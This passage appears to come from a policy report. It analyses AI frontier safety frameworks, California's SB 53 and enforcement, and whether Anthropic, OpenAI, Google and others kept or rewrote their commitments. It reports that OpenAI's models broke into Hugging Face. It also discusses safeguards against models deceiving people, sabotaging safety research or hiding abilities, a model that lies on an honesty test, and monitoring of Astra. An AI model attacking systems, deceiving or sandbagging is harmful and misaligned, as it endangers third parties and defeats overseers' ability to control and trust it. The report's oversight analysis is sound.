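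Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) makes the related complaint that the law doesn't require companies to mitigate catastrophic risk. This is true in that the law sets no minimum, but a company that has promised a particular safeguard must apply it.

Legislators also removed some checks that would have discouraged developers from making modest promises. CSIS reports that in July 2025 California added a requirement for developers to hire outside evaluators, then removed it from the final text, and that New York dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition. A California State Assembly analysis records that amendments removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

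This design can penalize the much more cautious of two developers. Suppose each finds signs that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Birch's developer has promised to stop training within two days, and it stops on the third. Larch's developer has promised only to "consider appropriate measures", and it keeps training after considering them. Only Birch's developer can be fined for breaking its framework, so a lawyer reviewing both frameworks beforehand would presumably have recommended Larch's vaguer wording.

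It's hard to tell how much this affects what companies write. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally weeks after SB 53 took effect. The timing could suggest that it wanted to reduce its legal exposure, but it is equally consistent with Anthropic's own explanation, which was about competitors. Companies also have some reason not to weaken their frameworks, because they must publish a justification that customers, staff and journalists can read.

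The separate documents that companies write for regulators may also make it unclear which commitments are legally binding. If OpenAI broke a clause in its Preparedness Framework that is not in its Frontier Governance Framework, a court might first have to decide which document counts as its framework under SB 53. The law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, which sounds broad enough to include both. But a company could argue that it is bound only by the document it published to comply with the law.

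### Disclosure first, rules later

The main defence of this design is that nobody knows enough yet to write good detailed rules. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, policymakers who act early risk entrenching rules that don't work, but waiting for evidence leaves the public exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to reduce this dilemma by producing evidence that later laws can draw on. Because the companies hold most of the expertise, the law relies on them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies verify their claims.

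The phrase comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after the veto. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead that report, also worked on the Carnegie report, and has since joined Anthropic. One of the Carnegie report's advisers has joined OpenAI. These connections don't make the argument wrong, but the people making it aren't independent of the law they're judging.

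The argument is strongest for disclosures that companies can't easily avoid. Before SB 53, a company could release a model without publishing any results, as xAI did with Grok 4. A large developer covered by the law now has to publish at least a summary. The state also gets regular information about unreleased models that companies use internally, which the public rarely hears about.

SB 53 is weaker on verification. It gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a company or test its models, and the final law left out the audit requirement that might have filled the gap. Verification therefore depends largely on whistleblowers and the Attorney General's general investigative powers. The law's new protections cover employees who report violations to the Attorney General, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.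 Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The evidence may also be hard to use. Each company defines its own thresholds and picks its own tests, so two transparency reports might contain almost nothing comparable. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will report every year on the incidents it has reviewed, but the public version will be anonymised and aggregated. It could show that incidents are becoming more common without showing whether companies with stricter frameworks have fewer of them.

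Singer and colleagues accept that SB 53 should be followed by further rules, and that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Their case depends on legislators writing those rules. If they don't, California will have collected many disclosures about risks that companies remain free to accept.

### What a fine is worth

California's maximum fine for a single violation is $1 million. Large developers have more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine is less than 0.2% of any covered company's annual revenue.

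Suppose Larch's developer has revenue of $20 billion a year, and its framework requires two weeks of outside testing before a release. Larch will bring in $1.5 million in profit a day, and its successor will replace it on a fixed date either way. Skipping the tests would give the company 14 more days of sales, worth $21 million in profit. The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, less than one day's profit from Larch.

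If the company were certain to be caught, the Attorney General would have to prove more than 21 violations, each punished at the maximum, before skipping the tests lost money. If it had only a one-in-four chance of being caught, the figure would rise to more than 84. Under the other regimes the sums look like this:

| Rules | Violations needed to outweigh $21m if the company is certain to be caught |
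|---|---|
| California | 22 |
| New York and Illinois | 8, costing $22m |
| New York before the amendment | 2, costing $40m |
| EU AI Act | 1, with a maximum of $600m |

The total fine would depend heavily on how courts count violations, and SB 53 doesn't say what counts as one. Skipping the tests might be one violation, or one for each test. If the company also wrote in Larch's system card that it had followed its framework, that false statement would be another. The example also leaves out consequences other than the fine. If a state publicly caught a company cheating on safety, the company could lose customers and staff, and other regulators might watch it more closely. For a large developer, these consequences could easily cost more than $1 million, but only if somebody discovered the violation.

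### Enforcement so far

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the break-in at Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate security or monitoring. He also calls its safety promises deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The court has not yet ruled.

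Only Bonta's office can enforce SB 53, but neither of those accounts mentions a claim under it, and neither does the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A breach of SB 53 could still in principle support the Unfair Competition Law claim, because that law covers "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones.

The remedies may help explain why a prosecutor would choose the older laws. SB 53 provides only a fine when a company departs from its framework. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants injunctions, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. It would take 400 violations at that rate to match one maximum fine under SB 53, but an injunction could change how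 OpenAI tests its models. The state can also argue that a practice was unfair without identifying a definite promise that OpenAI broke.

A framework could still matter in a case like this because it is a public statement. If a company says publicly that it monitors its tests closely and it doesn't, the statement may be deceptive whether or not any AI law required it. Companies therefore have an incentive to promise little even in states that have no law on frameworks.

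Other states have sued OpenAI over harm to people who use ChatGPT. Florida filed its case on 1 June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state relied on consumer protection, negligence, product liability and nuisance law. The Associated Press counted at least eight states that had sued over the chatbot by November. These cases are about dangerous medical advice, encouragement of suicide and harm to children, rather than the catastrophic risks that frameworks address.

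In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots, especially for effects on children and teenagers. The commission used its power to study an industry. Such a study isn't an accusation of lawbreaking, but it can lead to later cases. The inquiry isn't based on a safety framework.

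The European AI Office has the strongest powers on paper. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a developer to reduce a risk. The European Commission, which includes the Office, can restrict the model or withdraw it from the market, and has been able to fine these developers since 2 August 2026. Signatories can use their adherence to the code to show that they meet the Act's duties, so a framework is central evidence of compliance in Europe even though breaking it isn't a separate offence. A developer with a very modest framework would also face more legal risk there than in California, because the Office can find that the framework doesn't meet the Act's requirements.

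The state laws may not last in their present form. CSIS describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the White House has since asked Congress for a national law that would regulate AI lightly and override state laws. SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with a federal law that takes precedence over it. Illinois would let a developer comply with a federal standard instead of its own Act only if that standard required independent audits at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's.

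## Checking whether companies kept their commitments

Anyone can check part of a company's behavior from what it publishes, without a prosecutor's power to demand internal records. The checker first finds the version of the framework that applied at the time, then lists each promise that has a deadline or a trigger. For each one, they search the company's system cards, posts and change logs for evidence that the company kept it, and mark it as kept, broken, changed before it came due or impossible to verify.

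"Changed beforehand" means the company rewrote or withdrew a promise before it came due. The company hasn't broken its word, but people who relied on the old wording didn't get what they expected.

### Four promises by Anthropic

Anthropic is a good company to practise on because it keeps old versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy online and logs the changes.

| Promise | Public record | Mark |
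|---|---|---|
| Report on the risk of sabotage by any new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic published a report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026 | Kept, for that model |
| Test models every three months (2023 policy) | Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that its latest round was three days late | Broken |
| Define the tests for each safety level by the time it has models at the level below (2023 policy) | Anthropic withdrew the promise in March 2025, two months before it switched on its level 3 safeguards | Changed beforehand |
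| Pause training if a new model matches one that needs level 3 security and that security isn't ready (2025 policy) | Checking this takes measurements from during training, which are internal | Impossible to verify |

The public knows about the late tests only because Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy. Anthropic also admitted that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, that it had replaced some of the specified tests of autonomy without updating the policy, and that its tests in one domain couldn't establish the safety margin the policy required. It judged that all of these shortfalls posed minimal risk. That is plausible for a three-day delay, but outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for the rest. Relying on self-reporting can also make a company that discloses its lapses look less compliant than one that hides longer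 delays.

The promises that nobody outside a company can verify matter most, because they tend to be the ones that could cost the company money or delay its work. Outsiders can easily see whether a company published a document on time, but it's much harder for them to see whether it paused a training run, restricted its own staff's use of a model or protected the model's weights. The promises that outsiders can check are therefore not a fair sample of all the promises.

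Suppose Larch's developer has made 20 promises. Outsiders find that it kept nine, broke one and changed two beforehand, and they can't verify the other eight. The developer could advertise that it had kept 90% of the promises anyone could check. But it may have kept anywhere from nine to 17 of the 18 promises it left in place, or 50% to 94%. Reading more public documents may not narrow that range much. If a score ignores unverifiable promises, a company can also raise it by hiding evidence of a breach.

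### The White House commitments

Sixteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on subjects such as testing, security and watermarking. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. They counted only evidence that the company itself had released by the end of 2024, not leaks or journalism. Two researchers separately answered all 30 questions for each company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

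The 16 companies scored 53.3% on average. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed a year after the first group. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

Companies averaged 92.2% on watermarking and similar ways of marking AI-generated content, but only 17% on the security of model weights. The watermarking average is inflated because half of the companies didn't make audio or image models, and most of those got full marks for having nothing to watermark. The eight companies that made such models averaged 83.9%, which is still higher than the average for any other commitment.

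The average for security is less certain. Wang and colleagues give 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The difference is due to Palantir, which gets full marks for security in their table, while their text lists it among the 11 companies with zero. Security has the lowest average with either figure.

A company that scored zero here may still have protected its weights. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, was a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to reveal its defences to potential thieves. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that for each security question, at least one company had published enough to satisfy it, so the others could probably disclose more without harm.

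The study therefore measures public disclosure. A zero can mean either that a company broke a promise or that nobody outside the company could verify whether it kept it, and a point doesn't always reflect good conduct. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, but they would presumably have reported this anyway to sell the models.

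The wording of the commitments made scoring harder. Wang and colleagues found that none of them defines satisfactory conduct. The version the first seven companies signed also covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a signatory that never built one could argue that it had promised very little.

Evidence on the 2024 Seoul commitments is thinner, and much of it concerns whether companies published a framework at all. They had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to do so, and six signatories still had not at the end of that year.

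### Disputed cases

xAI met the Seoul deadline only in form. Its February 2025 draft consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version followed in August, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Brittney Gallagher writes there for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that has accused several developers of breaking their promises, so hers is the case for the prosecution.

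The August version barred xAI from deploying a model that lies more than half of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts on its own, as coding models often do. Whether xAI broke its promise depends on whether the August text already made an exception for coding models, because an exception first mentioned when a company has a model that needs it should count for little.

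In Google's most familiar case, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, its equivalent of a system card, and published one in April. Google said that the March release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. But the public could already use the model, so the missing information was no less relevant. Google had promised the White House that it would publish reports on its models' capabilities and safety tests, but the promise set no deadline. It's fair to call the card late, but without a deadline it's harder to prove that Google broke its promise.

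A second dispute began on 12 February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied to it. Google later said it had also run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model.

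She may be right, but her case doesn't depend on this point. Better performance triggers the clause she quotes, so an old model that performs much better in a new mode would need new evaluations too. Google's second answer is stronger. If it did run further evaluations before the launch, it kept its promise to evaluate, and the fair complaint is that it didn't publish the results. Without them, that promise belongs under "impossible to verify".

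In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the company's first to reach "High" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's framework requires models at that level to have special safeguards against deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. It said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards, and had therefore violated SB 53, a California law.

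OpenAI answered that the Midas Project had misread the framework, although it conceded to Fortune (2026) that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model is also capable of long-range autonomy, meaning that it can pursue a goal by itself over a long period. It had tried to clarify this in the system card it released with the model. Under this reading, the safeguards were not required for the model, so OpenAI did not break the promise that the Midas Project accuses it of breaking.

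Anyone can work out what the clause means from the public text alone. Gallagher reports that two outside readers, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, found it unambiguous. Courts sometimes interpret an ambiguous contract against whoever drafted it. A framework isn't a contract, but the same approach would favour the Midas Project here and give companies a reason to write clearly. In practice, companies interpret their own wording. OpenAI published its interpretation in the same document that reported on the model's safeguards, and Anthropic's 2025 policy let its chief executive or the officer in charge of the policy decide what an unintentionally ambiguous clause meant.

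According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledges that it has no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. If so, OpenAI can't reliably detect the condition that, on its reading, would trigger the safeguards.

Similar doubts came up in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment for models it uses internally on a large scale. These safeguards are even harder for outsiders to check, because a company can use a model internally for months before it publishes a system card.

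### Changing the promise first

A company can change a promise instead of keeping or breaking it. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite is the clearest example because the 2025 and 2026 texts cover the same subjects.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing training | Required if a model in training matches one that needs level 3 security and that security isn't ready | Required only if Anthropic has a clear lead and can't show that risk is contained, or if every leading competitor can show this and Anthropic's protections are weaker |
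| Less careful competitors | Anthropic may lower its safeguards, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate | Anthropic starts from safeguards it can maintain alone and does more if it leads or if others do more |
| Theft of weights by states | Protection required once a model can dramatically speed up AI progress | Protection recommended for the whole industry |
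| Models with harmful goals of their own | A case that Anthropic has reduced the risk to an acceptable level, required once a model can replace a junior researcher | A similar case recommended for the industry; Anthropic promises to describe the risk in its risk reports |

The old policy also required Anthropic to withdraw a model from use if it couldn't otherwise make the model safe enough. But its commitment to hold back regardless of what its competitors did always had an exception. GovAI traces the exception to the first version, which allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, extended the exception to cases where any competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Since the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic begins with weaker safeguards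 that it might raise, instead of strong ones that it might lower.

In April 2026 Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too. In its change log, it describes the revision as mostly clarification, which is accurate, since a promise to consider pausing doesn't commit the company to doing so.

Readers can judge a revision partly by how close the old commitment was to taking effect. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing model weights, and it switched on its level 3 safeguards later that month. On 10 February 2026 it wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the level of a junior researcher, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming difficult. Two weeks later it replaced the junior-researcher threshold with a higher one.

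This timing is suspicious, but it also has an innocent explanation, since people often discover that a rule is badly written only when they have to apply it. Anthropic justified the security change specifically, saying that someone trying to build a biological weapon was more likely to get past a model's refusals than to steal its weights. It also published a report on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage, even though it had concluded that the model was below the old threshold. A revision deserves more credit when the company explains it in terms of the particular risk and replaces what it removed with something that can be checked.

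OpenAI changed its rules on the same two subjects in April 2025. Its first framework, from December 2023, allowed further development of a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was below Critical. Under the 2025 halt clause, OpenAI only has to specify adequate safeguards, which is easier than showing that they work. The 2025 version also added the exception for competitors' models. OpenAI has to say publicly that it is lowering its safeguards when it uses this exception, so outsiders should at least find out. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework again, so anyone checking its conduct over the summer should save a copy of the old text.

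### The argument over Anthropic's rewrite

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea for these policies in 2023, and later joined Anthropic and led the rewrite of its policy. His defence of the rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), is much blunter than the company's announcement. He writes that a voluntary pause by one company was never a core goal of the policies. He also accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

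Karnofsky mainly argues that the old policy was heading towards demands that Anthropic couldn't meet. The higher safety levels implied protecting model weights from state-backed thieves, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. He saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without halting development, possibly for years, or slowing it about as much.

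He thinks a pause by Anthropic alone would have achieved little, because some companies close behind would have treated it as an opportunity. It might not have persuaded governments either. He expects the evidence of danger to stay ambiguous for a long time, and a company that stopped work in the meantime would seem to be raising a false alarm.

Karnofsky also argues that the old policy was damaging Anthropic's judgement. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, because finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a pause. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result, but outsiders can't confirm that. His account is a good reason to be wary when any company finds that its model is just below a threshold.

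Karnofsky considered keeping the promise and invoking the exception for competitors when the time came, but decided that this would send a worse message, because other companies would learn that they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. He also wanted staff to work towards goals they could reach. The new policy replaces some of the old requirements with regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals that Anthropic doesn't treat as binding.

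Critics reply that a company still breaks its promise when it rewrites a commitment, even if it planned for the change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz treats the rewrite as a matter of trust, since Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Gallagher quotes a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". She adds that no current law prevents a company from weakening its commitments in this way.

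GovAI's researchers are more sympathetic and agree with Anthropic that one company can't solve the problem alone, but they still think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and they doubt a published report admitting high risk would get the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

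Much of this disagreement depends on whether Anthropic would ever have paused. Karnofsky doesn't believe that any frontier developer would stop for long because of such a policy, and GovAI's researchers had already thought it unlikely. If they are right, the old promise misled people and Anthropic was right to withdraw it. But the pressure that Karnofsky describes suggests that people inside the company took the promise seriously, since a rule that everyone expected to ignore wouldn't have given anyone a reason to skew the test results.

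That pressure arose because Anthropic both tested its own models and faced the consequences of a bad result. Anthropic responded by making those consequences less severe. It could instead have kept the promise and let someone else decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. This would have answered Karnofsky's objection about distorted judgement, but not all of his objections, because an outside evaluator would have faced the same ambiguous evidence and a pause would still have put Anthropic behind its competitors.

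The new policy goes a small way in that direction. It requires an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model that has reached the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out important information. Since late April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review in other cases and must approve the choice of reviewer. Anthropic wrote in February that none of its models yet required a review, though it was running pilots. GovAI's researchers point out that without an outside review, Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

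## Judging whether a framework changed a company's decisions

A company can keep every promise in its framework and still act as it would have without one. Suppose Larch's developer promises four weeks of outside testing before release, but the data centre that will run Larch for customers won't be ready for five weeks. The developer does the testing and launches Larch on the day it would have launched it anyway.

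Larger decisions raise the same problem. Suppose ten developers have frameworks, and each finds that its new model is dangerous. Eight delay the release, but six of them would have done so without a framework. All eight can truthfully say that they followed their frameworks, although the frameworks caused only two of the delays. An outsider can count the delays but has to guess how many would have happened anyway, because nobody can observe what those companies would have done without frameworks.

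### A test with five parts

Five questions improve the guess:

1. Did the company write the threshold before it had the results? A threshold written afterwards may only describe a decision the company had already made.
2. Did the evidence meet the threshold as written?
3. Did the response cost the company sales, time or computing power? A company might take a cheap precaution just for appearances.
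4. Does the timing fit? The response should follow the finding closely, without some other event that could have prompted it.
5. Are the rival explanations weaker? Fear of lawsuits, hope of good publicity, customer demand and government pressure can all lead to the same decision.

The fifth question matters most, and outsiders have the least evidence for answering it. A company could satisfy the other four and still have acted because its largest customer insisted, rather than because of its framework.

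The test also works better for sudden, visible decisions than for gradual ones. If engineers build a safeguard a year early because they expect a model to cross a threshold, their response comes before the finding. A framework can also have an effect in the wrong direction, as in Karnofsky's account of pressure at Anthropic to find that models were below a threshold.

| Decision | Threshold written first? | Evidence met it? | Costly? | Does the timing fit? | Main rival explanation |
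|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic adds level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Yes | Anthropic couldn't rule it out | Yes, amount unknown | Yes | Reputation for safety |
| OpenAI treats ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, July 2025 | Yes | Not definitively | Yes, amount unknown | Doubtful | The safeguards were ready by then |
| Anthropic finds Claude Opus 4.6 below its research threshold, February 2026 | Yes | Disputed | Little | No new restriction to date | Reluctance to cross the threshold |
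| Anthropic keeps Claude Mythos Preview from general release, April 2026 | None that Anthropic relied on | Not applicable | Yes | Not applicable | Caution outside the framework |
| OpenAI staggers the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Yes | Yes, for High | Yes | It followed a government request | Government pressure |
| OpenAI restricts and delays Astra, August 2026 | Yes | Not ruled out, then yes | Yes | For some measures | The Hugging Face break-in |
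| Moonshot removes cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, October 2026 | None known | Not applicable | Some lost ability | Not applicable | Criticism of an earlier model |

### Two Claude models released together

Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 does well on the test. In May 2025 it released the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards against misuse and theft. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 had this ability. But the model clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some related tasks, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested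 before.

Anthropic calls the decision a precaution, which makes it sound more voluntary than it was. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that its policy required the higher standard if a model reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic hadn't determined that for Opus 4, so the policy arguably required the higher standard even though the evidence didn't show that the model had reached the threshold.

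The company had begun preparing before it had those results. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it decided to put its next most advanced model under the stronger safeguards whether or not it had shown that they were necessary. It wanted to have the safeguards ready before the policy required them, and to start finding their faults. One would expect a company that takes a threshold seriously to prepare for it in this way.

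It is harder to judge how much the safeguards cost Anthropic. The company lists more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the model's weights and limits on how fast data can leave its secure systems. The classifiers add "moderate" computing costs and sometimes block legitimate questions, but Anthropic gives no total cost. Earlier that month, it had also made the security standard easier to meet.

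The best evidence against the rival explanations is Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic released alongside Claude Opus 4 without the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had the same reputation and the same lawyers for both models, but Sonnet 4's results did not approach the threshold. The comparison is imperfect because Sonnet 4 was also the cheaper model, which gave Anthropic a commercial reason to avoid adding costs to it. Still, a company acting mainly for publicity would have had little reason to treat the two models differently.

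### OpenAI's change of label

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later on weaker evidence. In June 2025 it still rated its o3 model below High in biology but expected upcoming models to reach that level, BGR reported. On 17 July it released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and run code, and treated it as High. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models had been close to the threshold and that a series of small improvements could carry a model across it.

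The test results were mixed. On 350 questions about problems in virology experiments, ChatGPT Agent scored no higher than earlier models. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, found it roughly equal to o3 on tasks that didn't require combining many sources. ChatGPT Agent correctly answered four of ten hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature, while o3 averaged 1.5.

*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post from the AI Lab Watch blog, argues that OpenAI had not ruled out dangerous capabilities in o3 either. o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, and the post says OpenAI never explained why that ability wouldn't meaningfully help a novice.

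If the post is right, OpenAI's label changed more than the evidence did. The company may have waited to call a model High until it had the safeguards to release one, so that the threshold never delayed a launch. It may also have had no obvious point at which to start using the label, since each model was only slightly better than the last, and chosen to be cautious in July.

Under either explanation, the framework probably influenced the work. OpenAI invented the High category and was preparing safeguards for it before it had a model at that level. The AI Lab Watch post notes that this was the first time OpenAI had argued that a system was safe because of its safeguards, rather than because it lacked dangerous abilities. The post is more critical of the security of the model's weights, because OpenAI's standard is so vague that outsiders can't check whether the company met it.

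NTI's *Risky Business* praises OpenAI for using the High classification without waiting for definitive evidence. That may well have been good practice, but it makes it harder to tell what effect the framework had. If a company can apply safeguards before the evidence meets the threshold, the decision depends partly on how cautious its leaders are, and they might have been just as cautious without a framework.

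### A survey of sixteen employees

The tests were even less useful in February 2026, when Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. The model had reached the top of most of the automated tests, so they no longer helped to rule this out. In one, it made a piece of code run 427 times faster. Anthropic's threshold was 300 times, which it considered equivalent to 40 hours of a human expert's work.

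Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Eleven thought Opus 4.6 was unlikely to be able to replace such a researcher even after three months of work on better tools for it. Three thought this was likely, and two thought it could do so already. Some of those five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, so Anthropic contacted all five. It concluded that each had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection, so it lowered its count from 5 of the 16 to 0.

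Checking odd answers is reasonable, but if Anthropic checked only the answers that favoured crossing the threshold, the count could only fall. Critics also objected that the survey asked whether replacement was more likely than not, when the company needed to rule it out. A researcher who put the chance at 30% would have counted as a "no".

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the decision went against the spirit of Anthropic's original policy, which he said would probably have required a temporary halt to development. The less demanding version in force by then would have required a written case about the risks.

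Anthropic was using the same version of its policy as it had for Opus 4. In 2025 it applied the stricter standard because it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. In 2026 it admitted that a clean ruling was difficult and that the margin was unclear, but it classified the model as below the threshold. The framework led Anthropic to assess whether the threshold had been crossed, but it's hard to see any evidence that it constrained the conclusion.

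### Releases held back in 2026

Two months later, Anthropic made a much more expensive decision. Claude Mythos Preview scored so much higher than Opus 4.6 that Anthropic decided not to make it generally available and instead gave it to partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The system card states that this decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements" (quoted in the discussion of *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*), although the company could have presented it as a success for its framework.

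Readers there disagreed about what this meant. One view was that the policy had failed to restrain the release of Anthropic's most capable model. A commenter replied that the model might pose a specific threat the policy wasn't meant to cover. Both readings imply that Anthropic will sometimes give up sales for safety when its framework doesn't require it, which weakens the case for crediting the framework on other occasions. Anthropic's explanation is also more believable than most, because the company gave up a chance to make its policy look good.

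GPT-5.6 Sol is easier to classify. OpenAI rated the model High for cybersecurity and released it in June to a limited group of customers. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report that OpenAI staggered the release after a request from the Trump administration, and that the government had to clear each customer first. The Next Web (2026) calls it the first frontier model launch by an American company with a government-managed access list. OpenAI might have limited access anyway, but the government's request is enough to explain the decision without assuming that the framework caused it.

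Astra is a harder case because OpenAI's framework and the Hugging Face break-in could explain many of the same measures. OpenAI had written the Critical threshold in April 2025. In the tests that supported the Critical finding, Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of attacks using known software flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra also did much better than Sol on the new test, and found two previously unknown flaws during it.

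The response had drawbacks for OpenAI and its customers, who probably didn't ask for it. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but outsiders would need its original launch plan to calculate how much time it lost.

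Two of OpenAI's measures can't be clear evidence that the threshold worked. OpenAI has said that the two-week training pause came after the break-in and was meant to make its systems more secure. It also stopped some uses of its models in research immediately after the incident, before it had announced any finding about Astra.

OpenAI's extra monitoring of Astra is probably the best evidence from 2026 that a threshold changed a decision. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as Sol. It says that on 7 August, after determining that Astra might be Critical, it extended this monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. Both models were subject to OpenAI's response to the break-in, but only Astra got the extra requirement.

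Even so, Astra was the more capable of the two. Managers who had just seen their models attack another company might have watched the stronger model more closely even without a framework. They also had reasons to do so publicly. Safety experts had signed a letter calling for countries to coordinate the pace of development. OpenAI used the same word, "pacing", for what it was doing (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The company also faced a growing risk of lawsuits, and California sued it in November.

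### A cautious decision without a framework

For comparison, The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up 9.5 points of a possible 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth.

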